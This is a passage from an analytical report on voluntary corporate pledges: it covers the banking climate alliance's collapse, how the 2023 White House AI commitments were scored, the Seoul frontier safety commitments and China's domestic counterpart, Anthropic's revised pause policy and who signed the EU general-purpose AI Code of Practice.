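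### Cost, home country or political exposure

The cost of keeping the pledge doesn't explain when the banks left. The American banks stayed once the threat of stricter enforcement had passed, then left two years later, although the terms had not tightened. Loosening the terms in 2025 didn't stop the departures. Cost probably did limit what the alliance could demand, since the banks' threats to leave in 2022 were about enforcement.

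A bank's home country explains the departures better. The first large banks to leave were American, and banks elsewhere left later. But nationality can't explain why those American banks joined and stayed for more than three years, or why Canadian, British and Japanese banks also left.

Political exposure explains both when banks left the alliance and why the departures spread to foreign banks. The American banks left after an election that strengthened the alliance's critics, and many large foreign banks also do business in the United States, where officials could investigate them. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) also links the mass departure to political pressure in the United States. A stronger test would compare foreign banks that have large American businesses with those that have small ones. If political exposure was decisive, the banks with large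 American businesses should have left earlier.

It explains less about the order in which the six American banks left. JPMorgan was the largest and presumably among the most visible, yet it left last. All six left within about a month, so the order may reflect little more than how quickly each bank decided.

One departure may also have made the next more likely. Suppose each of six banks gains 3 units from membership, and hostile politicians inflict 12 units of harm, split equally among the members. Each bank bears 2 and stays. If one leaves, the other five each bear 2.4 and still stay. Now suppose an election raises the total harm to 16. Six members would each bear about 2.7 and stay, but if one left for any reason, the other five would each bear 3.2 and be better off leaving too.

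Such a chain reaction would explain why a coalition could survive years of criticism and then collapse within weeks. A similar group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. Kacperczyk warns that such coalitions may collapse if leading members leave. Still, the election affected all six American banks at once, so they might have left at about the same time even if none had been reacting to the others.

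In the stability condition, regulatory threat keeps members in a pledge. It had the opposite effect on the American banks, because membership itself had become a legal and political risk that they could reduce by leaving. Sensitivity to politics can therefore make a firm both join early and leave early. The utilities under the most political pressure were the first to join Climate Challenge, because politicians wanted lower emissions. When politicians who opposed the banking alliance's pledge were gaining power, the firms closest to American politics left first.

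A bank that left the alliance may still have kept the practices it had promised. Goldman Sachs said it remained committed to its climate targets, and if it kept to them, it became what Lenox calls a loner rather than a free rider. UNEP FI says the alliance's guidance helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 targets for particular sectors. The alliance no longer has members, but banks can still use the guidance on their own, which by Pitofsky's reasoning carries less antitrust risk. Without a list of members, however, outsiders can no longer tell from a signature which banks have made the promise.

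## The White House AI commitments of 2023

AI developers signed their first major pledge to a government in waves, as electric utilities did in Climate Challenge. The later signatories again have the weaker record, but the reasons are harder to establish for AI developers than for the utilities.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, after it launched its AI product, Apple Intelligence.

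### What the companies promised

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lists eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour, which developers call red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who steals them can run the model.
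4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Label audio and images that AI has generated.
6. Publish what models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
7. Research harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These terms left companies a lot of freedom. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the July announcement didn't specify when a company may release its weights to the public, or how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. All of the companies could sign, even though Meta let people freely download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were more reluctant to do so. A pledge that settled the question of releasing weights either way would probably have attracted fewer companies.

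The White House also had no clear way to enforce the commitments, according to NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever" the federal government had, but said legislation was also necessary. Officials were already preparing an executive order, and the companies intended their promises to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. Ordoñez (2023) reported in *These tech giants are at the White House today* that people saw the pledges as a "bridge" to government action. In Dawson and Segerson's model, firms sign to prevent regulation. Companies that believed the White House's statements could not expect these commitments to prevent it, but they could hope to influence the rules that followed.

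The first two waves signed different versions of the commitments. In July, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September, they applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without having to test or report on any model until it caught up. The second wave therefore accepted broader terms than the July version would have given it, so those companies don't appear to have been waiting for an easier pledge.

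### Whom the White House approached

The White House began with a few leading developers. In May 2023 a senior official announced that Vice President Harris would meet the heads of "four companies at the forefront of AI innovation", according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The attendees included the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In April, three months before the first companies signed, a White House adviser had urged executives from several companies to consider watermarking, including two of the first signatories, OpenAI and Microsoft. Watermarking later became part of the fifth commitment.

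The White House hoped the pledges would help it get ahead of what some officials saw as a reckless initial release of the technology, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). That may be why it first approached the companies already releasing popular products. But officials also said in May that they were in constant contact with many other AI companies, so a company that missed the meeting may still have known about the plans.

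The day before the July announcement, officials would not confirm whether more companies would sign, but one said that others "may choose" to join and would be welcome. So from then on, other developers could have asked to sign even if the White House hadn't approached them.

On 16 August 2023, Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to six of the companies that "did not participate": Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. His office published the list in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). He said he was disappointed that they had not signed and asked whether they had committed to any of the measures, according to The Record's *Senator calls on Google, OpenAI and others to commit to AI safeguards*. Scale AI and Stability AI signed within four weeks and Apple within a year. The letters may have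 helped, but the White House may already have been talking to some of these companies.

Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral are not among the 16 signatories. By mid-August all three knew about the pledge and knew that an influential senator wanted them to act, so it is reasonable to call them holdouts from then on. The public record doesn't show whether the White House ever asked them to sign. It also doesn't show whether Apple refused in July 2023 or was never invited. AppleInsider, in *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House*, wrote at the time that the reason for Apple's absence was unclear.

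Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that established firms like agreements such as the White House commitments because they expect the rules to benefit them, while "the newcomers don't have a say". This could explain why smaller companies such as Midjourney or Mistral stayed out, but it is a general argument and not evidence about either company's decision.

### How the signatories scored

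The main evidence on what the companies did after signing comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. One indicator is whether a company includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

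The researchers searched for evidence that each company had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a point only if the company's own documents showed that it met the indicator, ignoring leaks and press reports. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted without publishing the details. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this information. Some had a good reason not to, since describing how they guard their model weights could help someone steal them.

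Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people giving points at random about half the time would agree on about 50%, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

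| Date of signing | Companies and scores | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, Adobe 36.7%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53.3%. The September scores in the table average 42.9%, slightly below the published 44.6%. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% in its text but at 47% and 40% in its scoring grid, and the published averages use the grid. The researchers' detailed notes support the lower score for Scale AI. Adobe's score is correct because it met 11 of the 30 indicators.

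Palantir's score depends on how one treats the commitment to protect model weights. The researchers gave the company full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, the most advanced ones. The paper therefore has two averages for that commitment, 22.9% with Palantir's full marks and 17% if Palantir gets zero. The 17% figure is better, since leaving Palantir out gives about 18%. By any of these figures, companies did worse on this commitment than on the other seven.

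### The Frontier Model Forum

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum separates high scorers from low scorers even more clearly than the date of signing. The Forum, a non-profit industry association for developing advanced AI safely, publishes technical reports on safety practices and lets members share information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announced the first commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

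These six were the only members at the end of 2024. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories, and every member scored higher than every non-member. The four founders had the four highest scores.

The second commitment asked companies to establish or join a body of this kind, so the pledge could have led to the Forum. But the founders were probably planning it before they signed, since five days is a short time to set up an association. If so, they promised something they already intended to do. The government's support may still have helped. Ee and O'Brien suggested that it might ease concerns that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety.

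Membership in the Forum also raises a company's score directly, because the researchers awarded points on two indicators largely for belonging to it. Without those indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks by only three or four points.

### Why the first wave scored higher

Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first wave's business practices better than the second's. Officials' statements in July 2023 are consistent with some signatories already doing part of what they pledged. FedScoop reported that, according to one official, the commitments would change the status quo for the companies in some cases, which implies that in others they would not. The White House also said that some companies had already carried out some of the commitments, according to a CNN report cited in Augusta Free Press' *Seven AI companies commit to outside testing and investment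 in cybersecurity*. But these remarks were only about the first wave, so they can't show that it was ahead of the second.

Extra time explains little of the difference. The first wave signed 53 days before the second, and both had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Even if the first seven companies had started from zero when they signed and earned points at a steady rate, those 53 days would account for only about 7 points. Time may matter more for Apple, which had about five months.

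Some companies may also have scored higher because they had more staff to write policies and reports, even if their conduct was no better. But larger companies did not consistently score higher. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while the much smaller Anthropic came second.

The results for each commitment are also evidence against this explanation. The next table shows the share of indicators each wave met, calculated from the researchers' scores using the lower figures for Palantir and Scale AI.

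| Commitment | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 0% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% |
| Help with society's problems | 43% | 33% |

The second wave trailed by only 15 points on public reporting but by 65 points on rewards for reporting flaws, where Adobe was the only second-wave company to earn a point. This suggests that the second wave's main problem was not a lack of people to write documents, which should have hurt public reporting most. Staffing could still explain part of the difference, because a company might publish a standard description of its model but nothing about its security.

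The first wave also faced more questions. Wang and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review article published a year after the first commitments. For that article, Melissa Heikkilä asked only the first seven companies what they had done. All replied except Inflection, which also had the lowest score of the seven. A company that expects such questions has more reason to keep a public record of its work.

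Another explanation is that the indicators suit some companies better than others. Scale AI tests other developers' models as a business, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because the researchers scored it on Donovan, its own product for military and intelligence work. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but also got no point, because there was no evidence that they covered the required risks, including national security. Adobe's fairness research earned no points under the seventh commitment, even though that commitment mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

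The poor fit also raised some second-wave companies' scores. Companies automatically received full marks for labelling audio and images if they didn't generate any. This applied to six of the eight second-wave companies and two of the seven in the first wave. Leaving out the labelling commitment widens the gap between the waves from 26 points to 30.

A fairer comparison would use only Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, the second-wave companies whose scores were based on their own language models. They averaged 49%, while the other four each scored 36.7%. Poor fit may therefore account for about 6 points of the 26-point gap. Extra time might account for another 7, which leaves about 13 points that neither explains.

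Better practices before signing could explain much of the remaining difference, but they don't show whether the companies or the White House determined who signed first. Companies with strong safety practices may have been the quickest to accept, or the White House may have approached them first. In the second case, the first wave would score higher even if every company had accepted as soon as officials asked. The July text suggests the second, because the models it used to define the industry's frontier all came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, four of the first seven signatories. If the White House decided the order, the date a company signed is weak evidence of how willing it was to sign.

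Inflection signed with the first wave in July but scored no higher than the weakest second-wave companies. It was the only first-wave company outside the Forum, and no second-wave company was a member. Because the two groupings overlap so much, the study can't show whether high scores are associated with signing early or with belonging to the Forum. The White House probably started with the leading developers, most of which already had more safety work to report.

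### The missing comparison with non-signatories

The study covered only companies that signed the pledge, so its scores can't show which kinds of company were more likely to join. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral, which did not sign, might have scored well above or well below the signatories. Comparing early signatories with late ones doesn't solve this, because both groups chose to join.

The study can't show what signing changed either, because a company could earn points without changing anything after it signed. The researchers scored each company once, and their automated search covered what it had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children was based on even older evidence, a 2019 source about its role in a task force against child sexual abuse material.

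After signing, Anthropic and OpenAI took the new step of agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models before and after release. The pledge may have encouraged this, but the other 14 signatories earned no point for sharing information with the government, so signing alone was not enough to produce such an agreement.

Archived company websites could supply some of the missing evidence from before July 2023, and transparency scores that include non-signatories allow a partial comparison with signatories. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did to meet each commitment and whether the pledge changed their plans. These reports would at least show when new practices began. Companies' claims about what they would have done without the pledge would be less reliable, because companies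 have an interest in presenting old plans as new.

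## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen developers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The deadline makes it easier to check which signatories kept their commitments than it is for the White House commitments, which set no date by which a company had to produce anything.

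### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the commitments. Each company promised to assess its models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. It would describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

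The eight White House commitments did not require a company to stop developing or deploying a model. The Seoul text added that promise and repeated the eight commitments in slightly different words, from red-teaming to using AI for the world's greatest challenges. Mistral, which had not signed the White House pledge, therefore accepted much the same practices ten months later, along with the promise to stop. Its earlier absence probably had little to do with the practices themselves, unless it signed at Seoul without planning to carry them out.

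The terms still gave companies a lot of discretion. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusted. The promises about models covered only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer well behind the leaders could therefore argue that it had no model to assess, though it had still promised to publish a framework. Companies could keep commercially sensitive details private and change their approach later, provided they told the public why it had changed.

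### Signatories by country

The UK government named the first 16 signatories in its press release for the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. It added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced models, counts four additions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and its lists of signatories show which companies they were.

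| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral | |

### Why the pledge attracted firms from more countries

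Nearly all the signatories of the White House pledge were American, but two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the Seoul commitments. The simplest explanation is that South Korea was a host. Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research didn't sign, but the next day they joined Naver, Samsung and several American companies in a separate, more general promise to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. It isn't clear whether anyone had asked those four to sign the frontier pledge.

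Prestige may have mattered more to the firms from the Emirates and China. In the UK government press release, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute said it was delighted to join "the other global AI players", and G42's technology chief said his company was proud to join the coalition. Companies say such things in most press releases, so this is weak evidence. But only signatories got a place on the same list as OpenAI and Google, and that was probably worth more to developers little known abroad.

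Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only one to sign at the time. Singer doesn't name the others, so we can't tell whether a particular company, such as DeepSeek, was invited and declined.

Zhipu seems unusually willing to deal with outsiders. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had experts grade nine developers. The index records that Zhipu's chief executive also signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Of the three Chinese companies in the index, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey.

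Neither host government was threatening a rule that firms could avoid by signing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the magazine asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Companies also had reason to expect few consequences if they broke their commitments. At the previous summit, in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

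The deadline was almost nine months away and there was no penalty for missing it, so firms gave up very little by signing. Suppose the publicity is worth 3 to a firm, and the embarrassment of later failing to publish a framework takes away 2. A firm that can write a framework by spending 1 signs, publishes and gains 2. A firm that would have to spend 4 signs but doesn't publish, and still gains 1. If the governments had required a finished framework at signing, the second firm would have lost 1 by joining and would have stayed out. Making it this easy to sign therefore delays self-selection until the framework is due.

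### Which signatories published a framework

In early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft and Nvidia had published a framework, bringing the total to 12.

| Home country | Published by December 2025 | No full framework by then |
|---|---|---|
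| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral |

IBM and Samsung partly fulfilled the commitments. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR lists both separately from the 12.

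The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, made a stricter count when it graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to keep some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, summarises the same tracker as six companies that kept the promise, four that partly kept it and six that fell short. METR's early list also has six of the original 16 without a full framework, and these are probably the same six that fell short.

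Mistral and Zhipu still hadn't published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its index doesn't cover the other six companies in the right-hand column, so their status since December 2025 is less certain.

Nine of the 11 American companies published the framework they had promised, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Part of this gap reflects how advanced the companies were. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all competing to build the most capable models, and all five are American and published frameworks. Without them, four of six American companies published, compared with three of nine others, and the gap narrows from about 49 percentage points to 33. With so few companies, one more framework would change these figures considerably.

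Size explains less. IBM and Samsung are among the world's largest technology companies and didn't produce a full framework, while Magic, a small start-up, did. Home country isn't decisive either, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi and only G42 published a framework.

The leading companies may have kept their commitments because they had the least left to do. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted at the time that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks and the other companies didn't, so the pledge can't have caused those three. The other nine companies published theirs after the summit, which is better evidence that joining had an effect than anything in the record of the White House pledge. Some of them may have been planning a framework anyway, and new laws have since added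 pressure. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Signatories that hadn't published a safety framework scored much like developers that never signed. The institute's reviewers gave Mistral an F and Zhipu a D− for the quality of their safety frameworks, and gave the same two grades to DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed. The five signatories in the index that had published a framework received between a D, for xAI, and a B−, for Anthropic. Some of this difference is automatic, because reviewers have little to grade when a company hasn't published a framework.

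### How much the frameworks contain

Even publishing a framework may require little of a company. The forum post warned in 2024 that people might not notice if a company published a "basically meaningless" one. It also noted that most of the signatories had no staff working on how to test for dangerous capabilities.

Later reviews found serious gaps in the frameworks. According to METR, nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. That isn't necessarily a breach, since the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 and found a median of about 18%, while a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell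 whether a company had kept them.

A published framework is therefore better evidence of a developer's intentions than a signature, though still not strong evidence. The most demanding part of the pledge is the promise to stop, which a company has to keep only if a model reaches a threshold and its safeguards prove inadequate.

### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Most large Chinese developers signed a domestic pledge but not the Seoul one. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. Only three of the 17, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, also signed the Seoul pledge, and no other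 Chinese company did.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or date |
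| Testing | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with attention to uses such as healthcare and finance |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Singer thinks the wording is close enough to suggest that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He suggests that the Chinese version omits red lines because they could look too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The Chinese terms are broader in some ways, since a company can't avoid them by arguing that its models are behind the frontier. But they leave out the deadline for a framework and the commitment to stop, the two promises that would be easiest to check or most expensive to keep.

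Chinese companies also had more reason to care about the domestic pledge. A think tank under the ministry announced it, and Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that joined could expect a say in future regulation, or at least early notice of it. Refusing to join an initiative the ministry backed would also have carried some risk. The Seoul pledge, run by the British and South Korean governments, offered no such access to Chinese regulators and carried no such risk for companies that declined.

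Absence from the Seoul list is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese developer takes less care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) adds that China already regulates advanced AI, so its companies rely less on self-governance. Reviewers for the institute's 2026 index, however, wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" in dealing with the most extreme risks.

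The think tank and its partners launched a revised version in Shanghai in July 2025. The text published by Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, adds promises to assess how people could misuse AI in frontier fields and to share experience with other countries, but it still has no promise to stop. The think tank said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the terms into practice.

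### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

Publishing a framework doesn't prevent a company from weakening it later. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor gave the reason in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

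The argument for such a condition is that if a company pauses alone, its rivals will still build equally dangerous models, perhaps with less care. The pause would then set the company back a great deal without making anyone safer.

But developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the exception applies where a promise to pause would matter most. A company with a long lead can pause without losing much and might do so without a promise. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the exception applied, because the size of a developer's lead depends partly on models its rivals haven't released.

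The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wanted Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

It is debatable whether the change breaks the Seoul pledge. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, with no exception for a company in a close race. But the text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", and this allowance covers the paragraph containing that promise. On a generous reading, a company that publishes its reasons has complied, while a stricter reading lets it change how it manages risks but not accept risks it had called intolerable.

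Comparing companies by the promises they have weakened would be misleading. The four companies that the reviewers criticised for this also received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu avoided the criticism because they had no published framework to weaken.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three set the same kind of condition: well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, must stop at the same time and on identical terms that others can verify. This works like a participation threshold, but nobody has announced how many developers must agree, what would trigger a pause or who would decide, so each company can keep waiting for the others.

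## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has set duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The EU Code of Practice describes one way to meet the duties, and a provider that doesn't sign it has to find another. Because the duties apply to every provider however many sign, companies have less room to wait for their rivals than a developer that will pause only if its rivals do, which can wait indefinitely. *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, calls the Code a "co-regulatory instrument".

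Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including AI developers, academics and copyright holders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code fills a gap until European technical standards are ready. Those standards are expected in August 2027 or later, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

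In the five-firm example, firms signed to prevent regulation, and a free rider could benefit without contributing. The AI Act applies no matter how many firms sign the Code, so that kind of free riding can't explain Meta's refusal. Each provider instead compares the cost of following the Code with the cost of proving in another way that it obeys the law. A high-cost holdout is then a firm for which following the Code costs more than proving compliance its own way.

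### What a signatory gains

The European Commission has published guidance on how it will treat companies that sign the code and those that don't. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Can rely on the Code | Has to use other adequate means and report them to the AI Office |
| Explanation | Follows the Code's measures | Should explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's |
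| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether the firm keeps to the Code | May receive more requests for information, and for access to test its models |
| Slow start | The AI Office assumes good faith if the firm needs time to carry out every measure | No such assurance |

Refusing to sign the Code saves a company less work than it might seem, because the company may still have to go through the Code and explain where its own practices differ. It may also have to provide further explanation whenever it modifies a model, since the AI Office expects to need more detail from non-signatories about those changes.

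Only signatories receive these benefits, and the Commission advertised them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The EPA, by contrast, said that joining 33/50 would not affect enforcement, although Innes and Sam later found that participants had fewer inspections.

The Code is easy to join and to leave. A senior executive signs a form and emails it to the Commission. There is no deadline, and signatories may withdraw at any time. If the Code changes, they can decide whether to sign the new version. Any provider can sign, so every provider that hasn't is a holdout, whereas a company missing from the White House commitments of 2023 may not have been invited.

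### The three chapters

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers ways to meet the legal duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act classifies these models as carrying "systemic risk". Their providers have to test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Other companies may sign the chapter if they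 say which of their models they will apply it to.

Commitment 8 shows how detailed the chapter is. It requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management is working. The company must describe these responsibilities in its safety framework, give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment, so signing doesn't remove all uncertainty about what the law requires. Like Responsible Care's codes, Commitment 8 prescribes management practices without setting numerical targets, but AI developers answer to a regulator.

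### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full Code, as did Cohere, the German developer Aleph Alpha and some smaller firms. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company had signed when the Code took effect, according to TechInformed. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that did not sign.

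Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight signed the Code in full, xAI signed one chapter and 11 didn't sign any of it. The 11 include Meta, Nvidia and all seven companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Some of them may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU, in which case they have no duties to meet. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had all joined the Seoul pledge, so a general reluctance to sign foreign pledges doesn't explain why they didn't sign the Code. No regulator enforced the Seoul pledge, and by December 2025 none of the three had published the framework they promised there.

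Mistral's signing of the full code is also hard to interpret. By June 2026 it had not published a safety framework, although the Safety and Security chapter requires covered providers to have one. Mistral may have given regulators a framework without publishing it, or its models may not have been advanced enough for the requirement to apply. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which explanation is correct.

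Some companies signed the Code despite reservations about it or the AI Act. Google signed while warning that both could slow Europe's development of AI. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law and requirements that expose trade secrets. A Microsoft executive wrote that the company was signing to build trust in its models, but that the Act "would benefit from simplification". Aleph Alpha was more enthusiastic. Its *A Signature and a Stance* says that the AI Office invited the company to contribute to the drafting and that the Code reflects values it already held. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it planned to change anything.

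### What Meta and xAI said

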